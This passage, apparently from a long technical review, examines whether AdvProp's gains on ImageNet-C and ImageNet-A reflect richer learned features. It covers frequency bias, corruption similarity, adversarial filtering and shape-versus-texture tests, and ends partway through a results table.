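AdvProp's advantage on ImageNet-C holds at either image size, but it could still come from training on images that resemble the test distortions. Adversarial perturbations look rather like faint noise. Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are kinds of noise, and several others damage fine detail. A network that had only learned to ignore noise would score better on those corruptions without recognising objects any better in general.

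### High and low frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses spatial frequency to explain which corruptions adversarial training helps with. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry edges and fine texture. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Fog and contrast changes also mainly affect these frequencies, while noise spreads evenly over all frequencies and blur removes the high ones.

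Networks use both low-frequency and high-frequency information. Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet images until only high-frequency detail remained, nearly invisible to a person, and a network trained and tested on these images classified more than 50% correctly. Such detail is useful on clean photographs, but noise easily obscures it. Training on noisy or adversarial images should therefore make a network rely more on low frequencies, which would help against noise and blur but make it more vulnerable to fog.

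To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always at the same strength. An ordinary network did well only at the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or on adversarial images did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. When the added noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

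The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits from AutoAugment because both are also test corruptions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
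| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

The noise-trained network gives the clearest support. It loses under three points on clean images but 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. The adversarially trained network's results are harder to interpret because it loses nine points on clean images, 17 on fog and five on contrast, so only its fog loss is larger than its clean loss. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested noise training but not adversarial training. Noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered its accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

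Training on noise with the same frequencies as a test distortion does not always help. Yin and colleagues also made "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption, and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little energy, but can't ignore low ones without losing most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as less straightforward than robustness to noise.

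### AdvProp by type of corruption

Xie and colleagues report only total mCE, so we can't tell from their results whether AdvProp has the same weakness. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion break down results by corruption for CIFAR-10-C in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021). They trained a ResNet-18 with each method and chose the attack strength that gave the best accuracy on the corrupted images. The table below gives accuracy in percent, averaged where a row covers several corruptions. The last column is for a network trained only on adversarial images, with a weak $L_2$ attack.

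| Test images | Vanilla | AdvProp | Adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| Three kinds of noise | 52.9 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Four kinds of blur | 74.8 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Elastic, pixelation and JPEG | 80.1 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Snow and frost | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.8 | 92.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 88.2 | 77.5 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 68.6 | 63.5 |

AdvProp's results fit the frequency account. Accuracy improves by an average of 24 points on the three kinds of noise, compared with 4.7 on the other 12 corruptions, so noise makes up more than half of the total gain. Accuracy on the contrast corruption falls by 7.8 points, even though clean accuracy barely changes.

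Fog doesn't fit this pattern, since AdvProp loses only 0.3 points there, while training on adversarial images alone loses 11. AdvProp uses its main batch-norm layers only for clean images, which may preserve the network's use of low frequencies. AdvProp also gains about five points on snow and frost, which look nothing like an adversarial perturbation. So its benefit on CIFAR-10-C is uneven, but it doesn't come only from learning to handle noise.

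The profile could differ on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so changing a single pixel affects a much larger part of the object than it would in a 600-pixel-wide photograph.

### Weak attacks and much larger distortions

The training distortions are far smaller than the test distortions, so AdvProp's gains can't be explained as practice on distortions of about the same size. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, the best $L_2$ attack had a strength of 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On the same scale, the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C ranges from 2.2 to 5.3, or 22 to 53 times as large.

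Kireev and colleagues draw on earlier work to explain how such a weak attack can help. Every image lies some distance from the boundary where the network's answer changes. Adversarial training pushes that boundary away in the directions where it is closest, and this tends to increase the distance in random directions too.

Training on random noise is less flexible. In an image with many pixel values $d$, Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ almost always has nearly the same total size, about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.05$, that is 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. A network trained only on such images overfit to that noise level and did worse on weaker noise. Leaving half of the training images clean and doubling $\sigma$ for the rest raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. That beats AdvProp's 82.9%, but Gaussian noise is one of the test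 corruptions.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy under corruptions depends heavily on the strength of the attack. With an $L_\infty$ attack of $\epsilon = 1$, training on adversarial images alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 82.7%. With $\epsilon = 8$, a common choice for resisting attacks, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly worse than with standard training. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had judged adversarial training unhelpful against corruptions after testing networks trained to withstand strong attacks.

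However, they found almost no benefit when they repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which has larger, 224-pixel images and a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with vanilla training, 47.7% with the $L_\infty$ attack and 48.4% with the $L_2$ attack. AugMix reached 52.3%, and training partly on stylised images reached 53.7%. Accuracy on the ImageNet-R images of the same classes was 33.2% with or without either attack.

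Kireev and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training can match AdvProp without the auxiliary layers, and the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10-C. But they did not test AdvProp on ImageNet-100. The four teams that trained a ResNet-50 with AdvProp on full ImageNet all found clear gains on ImageNet-C. About half of EfficientNet-B7's gain came from the auxiliary layers. These layers may matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

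### Ordinary edits as an alternative

Adversarial images would be less special if ordinary edits produced the same gains. The testbed of Taori and colleagues lets us compare the two, and the table shows average accuracy, in percent, over its corruption settings.

| Network | Basic training | AutoAugment | RandAugment | AutoAugment and AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 43.8 | 45.3 | – | 49.9 |
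| B3 | 53.3 | 55.5 | – | 60.6 |
| B5 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| B7 | – | 62.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 |

For the six networks from B0 to B5, AutoAugment improves on basic training by an average of 2.6 points, and AdvProp adds another 4.1. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, AdvProp added almost nothing to AutoAugment's effective robustness in the smaller networks.

RandAugment does as well as AdvProp on B7, so a score of 69% is not by itself evidence of a benefit unique to training on adversarial images.

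The B7 result may be unusual, though. From B5 to B7, the average rises by 0.5 points with AutoAugment, 1.2 with AdvProp and 5.8 with RandAugment. Network size alone is unlikely to explain the RandAugment gain. RandAugment's strength is adjustable, and B7 may have been trained with stronger edits than B5.

RandAugment can also change brightness and contrast, which are both test corruptions. This overlap can't explain RandAugment's 6.3-point lead over AutoAugment at B7. Brightness and contrast make up four of the 38 settings, so accuracy on each would have to rise by about 60 points to produce the whole lead. The standard AutoAugment policy also includes both changes.

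Methods with the same average accuracy can do well on different corruptions. If the CIFAR-10 results are a guide, AdvProp may do better on noise and RandAugment on contrast. The two methods also differ clearly under the testbed's PGD attacks, where average accuracy at B5 is 50.2% with AdvProp, 34.4% with RandAugment and 35.2% with basic training. RandAugment improved accuracy on corrupted images without making the network more resistant to these attacks.

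Adversarial and ordinary changes can also complement each other. Kireev and colleagues developed a method that attacks several internal layers of the network as well as the pixels. When they added it to AugMix, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100. The 2.5-point gain on ImageNet-100 is larger than the 1.3 points the method adds to vanilla training on that dataset. For AdvProp, the most informative comparison would be between a B7 trained with RandAugment alone and one trained with both RandAugment and adversarial images, but the testbed does not include the second network.

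### New corruptions unlike the old ones

A test corruption can be familiar to a network even if it was left out of training, because the training distortions may resemble it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give the example of a network trained on images made by overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a photograph. These images look like motion blur, and the network does better on motion blur even though it never trained on that corruption.

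They measure this kind of similarity with the internal features of an ordinary network. For an edit or corruption $t$, they compute the average change it causes in those features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $\hat f(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The distance from a training method to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\;\big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

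where $A$ is a large sample of the edits that the method can produce and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The formula takes the closest edit, not the average one, because a few similar examples are enough. In one test, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

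They then trained networks with all 512 possible combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, distance predicted error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

A result from Yin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on every available corruption except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 94.5%, presumably because the training set still contained defocus blur. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

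To find out how much of the progress on ImageNet-C depends on such similarity, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They created 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples, and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error rate on both benchmarks. The table's first two columns of figures show error rates in percent, and the last shows the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remains on the new corruptions.

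| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method still beats ordinary training on the new corruptions, but each loses at least a third of the advantage it had on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, loses nearly all of its advantage. AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on ImageNet-C but are four points apart on the new corruptions. Methods that use a broad range of edits generally keep more of their advantage than methods built around noise.

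The results also depend on which new corruptions the benchmark includes. Without the checkerboards and one kind of noise, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues did not test AdvProp. The nearest method in the table is adversarial noise training (ANT), in which a second network learns to produce the noise that causes the classifier to make the most errors. ANT keeps about two fifths of its improvement. AdvProp may do better, because it fits each perturbation to a particular image and those perturbations need not stay noise-like. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network have more high-frequency energy than photographs do, while attacks on an adversarially trained network have roughly the same mix of frequencies as photographs. AdvProp generates new attacks throughout training,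 so its attacks may also shift toward the frequency mix of photographs. The trained AdvProp networks are public, so testing whether AdvProp keeps more of its improvement would only require running them on ImageNet-C-bar, with no new training.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on special edits, and found no consistent drop on the new corruptions. Two of the five are EfficientNet-B0s, one trained normally and one with Noisy Student. The Noisy Student network's error is 3.6 points lower on ImageNet-C (52.1% against 55.7%) but only 1.2 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar (52.2% against 53.4%). This is only one pair of networks, but it suggests that some of Noisy Student's benefit on ImageNet-C also comes from training on similar distortions.

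The similarity between training and test distortions may also explain why studies disagree about real photographs. Taori and colleagues found little transfer from synthetic corruptions to new photographs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found that training against artificial blur helped with naturally blurred pictures. Mintun and colleagues suggest that transfer happens when the real and artificial distortions look alike.

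### What counts as training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. AdvProp's adversarial images comply, since none of the 15 is an adversarial perturbation. It is less clear whether its ordinary training images do. Xie and colleagues trained their EfficientNets with AutoAugment, which edits brightness and contrast, and they do not mention removing those edits, whereas Yin and colleagues removed them. The vanilla networks were trained with the same edits, so the measured gain from AdvProp is unaffected. The edits do weaken the claim that AdvProp has the best results among models "not allowed to train with corresponding distortions", because some of the competing methods may have avoided them.

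Noisy Student is also a borderline case. Xie, Luong and colleagues applied two random RandAugment operations at high strength to each image used to train the student model. The possible operations include brightness, contrast and sharpness. Brightness and contrast share their names with test corruptions, and sharpness is closely related to blur.

Kireev and colleagues are stricter and use only random crops and horizontal flips in their main experiments, unless they are testing a particular augmentation. They also note a less obvious overlap between AugMix and the test corruptions, since reducing the number of colour levels produces something like JPEG damage. Mintun and colleagues go further and argue that a training edit deserves the same caution whether it is identical to a test corruption or only looks like one. By that standard, AdvProp's results on the three noise corruptions deserve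 less weight than its results on snow or frost.

Tuning on the four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C does not solve this problem, because two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble some of the 15 test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues chose the same attack strength in five of six cases whether they used the extra four or the test set. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back clearly different corruptions for the final test. *LAION-C* applies a similar idea to models trained on web images.

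## What a higher ImageNet-A score shows

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unedited, so AdvProp's gains there can't come from a resemblance between training and test distortions. Xie and colleagues list ImageNet-A among their "distorted" datasets, but it is the only set of new photographs in their results, so it provides much of the evidence for their claim about generalisation. B7 gained 7.0 points on it, ten times its gain on ordinary ImageNet. Most, and possibly all, of the difference between those gains comes from how the test set's makers chose the photographs.

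### How filtering bends the accuracy curve

Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that their ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, a procedure called adversarial filtering. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, so the filter leaves 200. A weaker network gets 650 of the 1,000 right, but nearly all of those are easy photographs that ResNet-50 also got right. If five of them are among the 200, it scores 2.5%. A network slightly stronger than ResNet-50 gets the same 800 right plus 20 of the 200, so it scores 10%.

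The stronger network leads ResNet-50 by two points on the full pool and by ten on the filtered set, because the filtered set is a fifth the size of the pool. The real filter kept 11% of the dragonfly downloads, so by the same arithmetic it would multiply a lead by about nine.

Real scores bend in the same place, around ResNet-50. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy rises from 56.5% to 76.1%, but ImageNet-A accuracy rises only from 1.8% to 2.2%. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. ImageNet-A accuracy rises by at least eight points for each ImageNet point only above the bend. Taori and colleagues call the bend a "knee" and fit separate lines to the networks on either side of it. On test sets built without adversarial filtering, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but later networks close the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering "does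 not necessarily lead to harder distribution shifts".

### AdvProp's gains against the predicted ones

If each point gained on ImageNet brings eight points on ImageNet-A, B7's gain of 0.7 points on ImageNet would account for at least 5.6 of the 7.0 points it gained on ImageNet-A. B5's gain of 0.6 would account for 4.8 of its 5.0. For B3, the same ratio predicts a gain of 1.6 points, but the actual gain is 0.1. However, B3's improvement on ImageNet may be smaller than the published 0.2 points. It is 0.04 in the testbed of Taori and colleagues, which predicts a gain of 0.3 on ImageNet-A.

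This calculation is imperfect because Taori and colleagues fitted the slope to accuracy on the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A uses, whereas AdvProp's 0.7-point gain is for all 1,000. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on those 200 classes, so they have fewer errors left to remove. Suppose B7 gets 5% of them wrong and AdvProp removes 4.5% of those errors, the same share as on the full set. Accuracy on the 200 classes then rises by about 0.2 points, and the rule predicts a gain of only 1.8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues also plotted the results against full ImageNet accuracy, and report that the choice of classes does not skew their findings.

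Xie and colleagues report full ImageNet accuracy for the vanilla EfficientNets beside their ImageNet-A scores, which allows a check that doesn't use the subset. B5 with AdvProp scores 84.3% on ImageNet, between vanilla B6 (84.2%) and vanilla B7 (84.5%). Those two score 34.5% and 37.7% on ImageNet-A, and a straight line between them gives 35.6% for a network at 84.3%. Vanilla B5 scores 29.4% on ImageNet-A, so the expected gain is 6.2 points. For B6 and B7 with AdvProp, the upper end of the line is the ImageNet-only EfficientNet-L2 from the Noisy Student study, which scores 85.5% on ImageNet and 49.6% on ImageNet-A. All figures in the table are percentage points.

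| Network | ImageNet gain | ImageNet-A gain predicted at eight for one | ImageNet-A gain predicted from vanilla EfficientNets | Actual ImageNet-A gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| B4 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| B5 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| B6 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| B7 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

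The eight-point rule overestimates the gains of the smallest networks, which are just above the bend, where the curve is still fairly flat. The predictions from vanilla EfficientNets are within 1.3 points of the actual gain for all eight networks. The three largest networks, which produced AdvProp's best ImageNet-A results, gained slightly less than predicted.

So AdvProp raises ImageNet-A accuracy about as much as switching to a larger vanilla EfficientNet that matches the AdvProp model's ImageNet accuracy. This explains why the ImageNet-A gain jumps from 1.5 points for B4 to 5.0 for B5. B5 gains twice as much on ImageNet, and in a range where ImageNet-A accuracy rises faster with ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Herrmann and colleagues trained with AdvProp fits the same pattern. It gained 0.7 points on ImageNet, as B7 did, but only 1.5 on ImageNet-A.

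Other differences between the models may affect this comparison. Larger EfficientNets also take larger images, which can help on ImageNet-A, so the vanilla line may be steeper than it would be at a fixed image size. If so, some of AdvProp's gain could exceed what a fixed-size line would predict. A different team also trained L2, using a different recipe.

ImageNet accuracy alone doesn't determine the ImageNet-A score. With mixed training, which lacks the auxiliary batch norm, B7 scores about four points lower on ImageNet-A than the vanilla line predicts, so the auxiliary layers seem to prevent a loss that mixed training would otherwise cause. B6 shows no such effect, because the 3.6 points that its auxiliary layers add on ImageNet-A match the vanilla line's prediction.

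### Robustness methods on a ResNet-50

Training methods that are supposed to improve robustness barely move a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new baseline, which scored 2.2%, and compared it with seven alternatives:

| Training method | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | 2.2% |
| Stylised images | 2.3% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
| Cutout (hides part of each image) | 4.4% |
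| MoEx (swaps feature statistics between images) | 5.5% |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 6.6% |
| CutMix | 7.3% |

CutMix, the best of these, also raises accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Taori and colleagues likewise found that robustness methods have little effect on a ResNet-50's ImageNet-A accuracy. But a ResNet-50 is at the bend, where even a useful method is unlikely to produce a large gain.

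The testbed's correlations also cover stronger networks. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNet-A, measured from the bent line, and effective robustness on other tests is 0.02 for corruptions, −0.02 for Stylized-ImageNet and −0.12 for PGD attacks. AdvProp's results on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet are therefore almost no evidence for its result on ImageNet-A, even though all three improve together.

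Changing the network helped more than changing the training. ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Res2Net-50, which replaces ResNet-50's building blocks with newer ones, scored 14.6%, and a small vision transformer of similar size scored 19.1%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its score to 11.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A's photographs, and it still scored below 2% on the rest.

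### The case for taking the score at face value

However, the photographs in ImageNet-A are real, and networks do fail on them. VGG, DenseNet and transformer networks also do badly, so the failures aren't peculiar to ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found recurring mistakes. For example, classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. In frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction jumps between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A network that gets such photographs right has overcome a weakness that mostly doesn't show up on ordinary ImageNet.

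A seven-point gain on ImageNet-A still means that the model classifies about 525 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly. That helps someone who has to sort pictures like these, even if a formula could have predicted the gain. ImageNet arguably even understates AdvProp's improvement, because most of its photographs are already easy for vanilla networks.

This reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't support the inference to richer representations. If a larger vanilla network with the same ImageNet accuracy gains just as much on ImageNet-A, the seven-point gain there reflects the same improvement as the 0.7-point gain on ImageNet, and isn't independent evidence that AdvProp changed what the network learns.

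### Label quality

Adversarial filtering tends to concentrate labelling errors. The filter keeps photographs that a network gets wrong, and a network that correctly recognises the object in a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong. If 1% of the dragonfly downloads had wrong labels and the filter kept all of those, they would make up 9% of the remaining photographs.

To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", and graduate students memorised the class list before choosing clear photographs that show only one class. This should have removed most of the errors. But the 90% estimate of human accuracy is based only on the students who built the set, so it is weak evidence of how often other people would agree with the labels.

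### Other filtered test sets

The bend also appeared in language research. Taori and colleagues describe SWAG, a filtered test of common sense on which the best model at publication scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. SWAG's successor, HellaSwag, used stronger models as the filter, while ImageNet-A still has its original ResNet-50 filter.

A stronger filter has its own problems. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Their procedure trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal features, removes the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats until few easy questions remain.

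On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. None scored above 45% after the strongest model was used to filter the questions. These filtered scores were so close together that a few questions could change the order, and the ranking depended heavily on which model did the filtering. Accuracy fell most for models built on the same base as the filter. The filter also kept disproportionately many questions on which human annotators disagreed. In two test sets whose questions people had written to fool a model, Phang and colleagues found similar signs of bias against that model.

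Comparing a ResNet with another kind of network on ImageNet-A may put the ResNet at a disadvantage. AdvProp's main comparison largely avoids this problem because it compares the same EfficientNet trained with and without AdvProp.

The study of zooming that introduced *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), another collection of difficult images, found that objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet tend to be near the centre of the image. A network can therefore score higher on both sets by in effect learning to zoom in.

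### Whether ImageNet-A still separates models

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still includes ImageNet-A as a challenging natural test set, although the best models now do very well on it. The table gives scores, in percent, for models trained on very large image collections. The linear-probe results come from *DINOv3* (2025), in which researchers froze each network and trained only a simple final layer on ImageNet. The zero-shot results come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), in which models chose among class names without any training on ImageNet labels.

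| Model | Test method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | linear probe | 84.8 | 56.5 |
| AIMv2 | linear probe | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | linear probe | 87.9 | 81.6 |
| SigLIP 2, g size | linear probe | 89.1 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| Perception Encoder, G size | linear probe | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SigLIP, B size | zero-shot | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| SigLIP 2, B size | zero-shot | 78.2 | 55.0 |
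| Perception Encoder, B size | zero-shot | 78.4 | 62.4 |
| DFN-H+ | zero-shot | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| CoCa | zero-shot | 86.3 | 90.2 |
| SigLIP 2, g size | zero-shot | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, G size | zero-shot | 85.4 | 92.6 |

Several zero-shot models score between 90% and 93% on ImageNet-A, at or above the students' estimated accuracy, so the top models have little room left to improve on this test. A difference of a point or two between them could be due to disputed labels.

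Below that level, models with nearly equal scores on ordinary ImageNet can still differ by several points on ImageNet-A. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP tie at 87.9% on ImageNet but are seven points apart on ImageNet-A. The B-size versions of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder use the same image size and have about the same number of parameters. They differ by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 7.4 on ImageNet-A.

The eight-point rule does not hold for these models. DFN-H+ scores 5.9 points higher than the small Perception Encoder on ImageNet and 17.2 points higher on ImageNet-A, or about three ImageNet-A points for each ImageNet point. The small Perception Encoder also scores 17.7 points higher than B7 with AdvProp on ImageNet-A, despite scoring 6.8 points lower on ImageNet. A model's ImageNet-A score can therefore be well above what its ImageNet accuracy predicts, but this is not the case for AdvProp's networks.

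## What direct tests of the representations show

The internal features of AdvProp networks would be better evidence of what they learned than their test scores. Xie and colleagues don't define "richer" features, but the word implies that an AdvProp network keeps the useful features of a vanilla network and adds new ones. If a network loses texture features as it gains shape features, its features are different but not richer in this sense.

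Researchers can test a network's representations directly by removing one kind of visual cue from the test images, by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on its features for a new task, or by inspecting its filters. Most of these tests have used networks trained only on adversarial images, and just a few have used AdvProp's networks. The closest substitute is a ViT-B/16 trained jointly on clean and adversarial images, in which Rebuffi and colleagues duplicated one learned input vector instead of the batch-norm layers. At test time, the vector for clean images puts the network in "clean mode" and the one for adversarial images puts it in "robust mode".

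### Shape against texture

The standard test of shape bias, called the cue-conflict test, uses Geirhos and colleagues' pictures in which shape and texture disagree. Each shape and each texture belongs to one of 16 broad classes. The tester ignores pictures for which the network names neither class, and computes

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

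Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 200 of 1,200 pictures, the texture in 600 and neither in 400. Its shape bias is 200 out of 800, or 25%. If further training cuts the texture answers to 200 and the shape answers stay at 200, the bias rises to 50%, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

Ordinary adversarial training greatly raises shape bias. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, a ResNet-50 trained only on adversarial images has a shape bias of 70%, compared with 22% for the vanilla version. The table below compares their accuracy, in percent, on altered versions of photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

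| Test images | Vanilla ResNet-50 | Trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 17.0 | 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Cut into patches and scrambled | 58.0 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 56.9 | 48.8 |

The adversarially trained network relies more on shape and less on texture. It does better when texture is missing and worse when shape is missing, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is 18 points lower. Other architectures follow this pattern less closely. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images, and AlexNet did better on ImageNet-C.

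Training on both kinds of image might avoid this trade-off. Rebuffi and colleagues report their ViT-B/16's accuracy on the cue-conflict images, presumably counting an answer as correct when it matches the shape. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Vanilla | Adversarial images only | Both, clean mode | Both, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6 | 76.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 |
| Cue-conflict pictures | 30.5 | 59.5 | 39.8 | 56.5 |
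| ImageNet-A | 28.0 | 12.4 | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.9 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.4 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet-C (accuracy) | 64.5 | 55.4 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

In clean mode, the network beats the vanilla one on every set. It gets most of the benefit of adversarial training on renditions and sketches, and it improves accuracy on photographs where adversarial training alone lowers it. Of the shape results, this one best fits the idea of richer features. But Rebuffi and colleagues don't report how often each network answered by texture, so the network may still have lost some sensitivity to texture.

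### Does shape bias predict accuracy?

Even a clear rise in shape bias might not explain AdvProp's gains. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. They ran every network themselves at 224 pixels because they had found that published scores often come from inconsistent image processing. The collection includes networks trained against PGD attacks of many strengths, but the categories they describe don't include AdvProp.

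Across all 48 networks, higher shape bias correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and two closely related datasets, including ImageNetV2. Only strongly texture-biased networks did well on ImageNet-A, but strong texture bias did not guarantee a good score. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, scored 10.4% worse on ImageNet-A than the best one, which had a shape bias of 17%.

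Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell. The best results on renditions, sketches and stylised images came at a bias of about 50%. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately linked to accuracy on those three sets and not clearly linked to anything else. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that their adversarially trained networks all used the same training recipe apart from the attack, so attack strength could be driving both shape bias and accuracy.

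They also point to an earlier counterexample on ImageNet-C. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that training on stylised edge drawings and similar images raises shape bias without making networks more robust to the corruptions. Xie and colleagues tie "global shape information" only to Stylized-ImageNet, and these results suggest they were right not to extend that explanation to ImageNet-C.

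### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Researchers have recently disputed what the cue-conflict test measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, 2025) object that it forces a choice between two cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and modern training methods reduce that reliance considerably. If they are right, it is wrong to describe normally trained networks as texture detectors, as is usually done, and a rise in "shape bias" is harder to interpret.

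*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, which is what a test of richer features needs. The table shows three ResNet-50s. (The paper computes cue-conflict bias in two ways, and the last column uses one of them.)

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
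|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Improved recipe ("A1") | 80.1% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |

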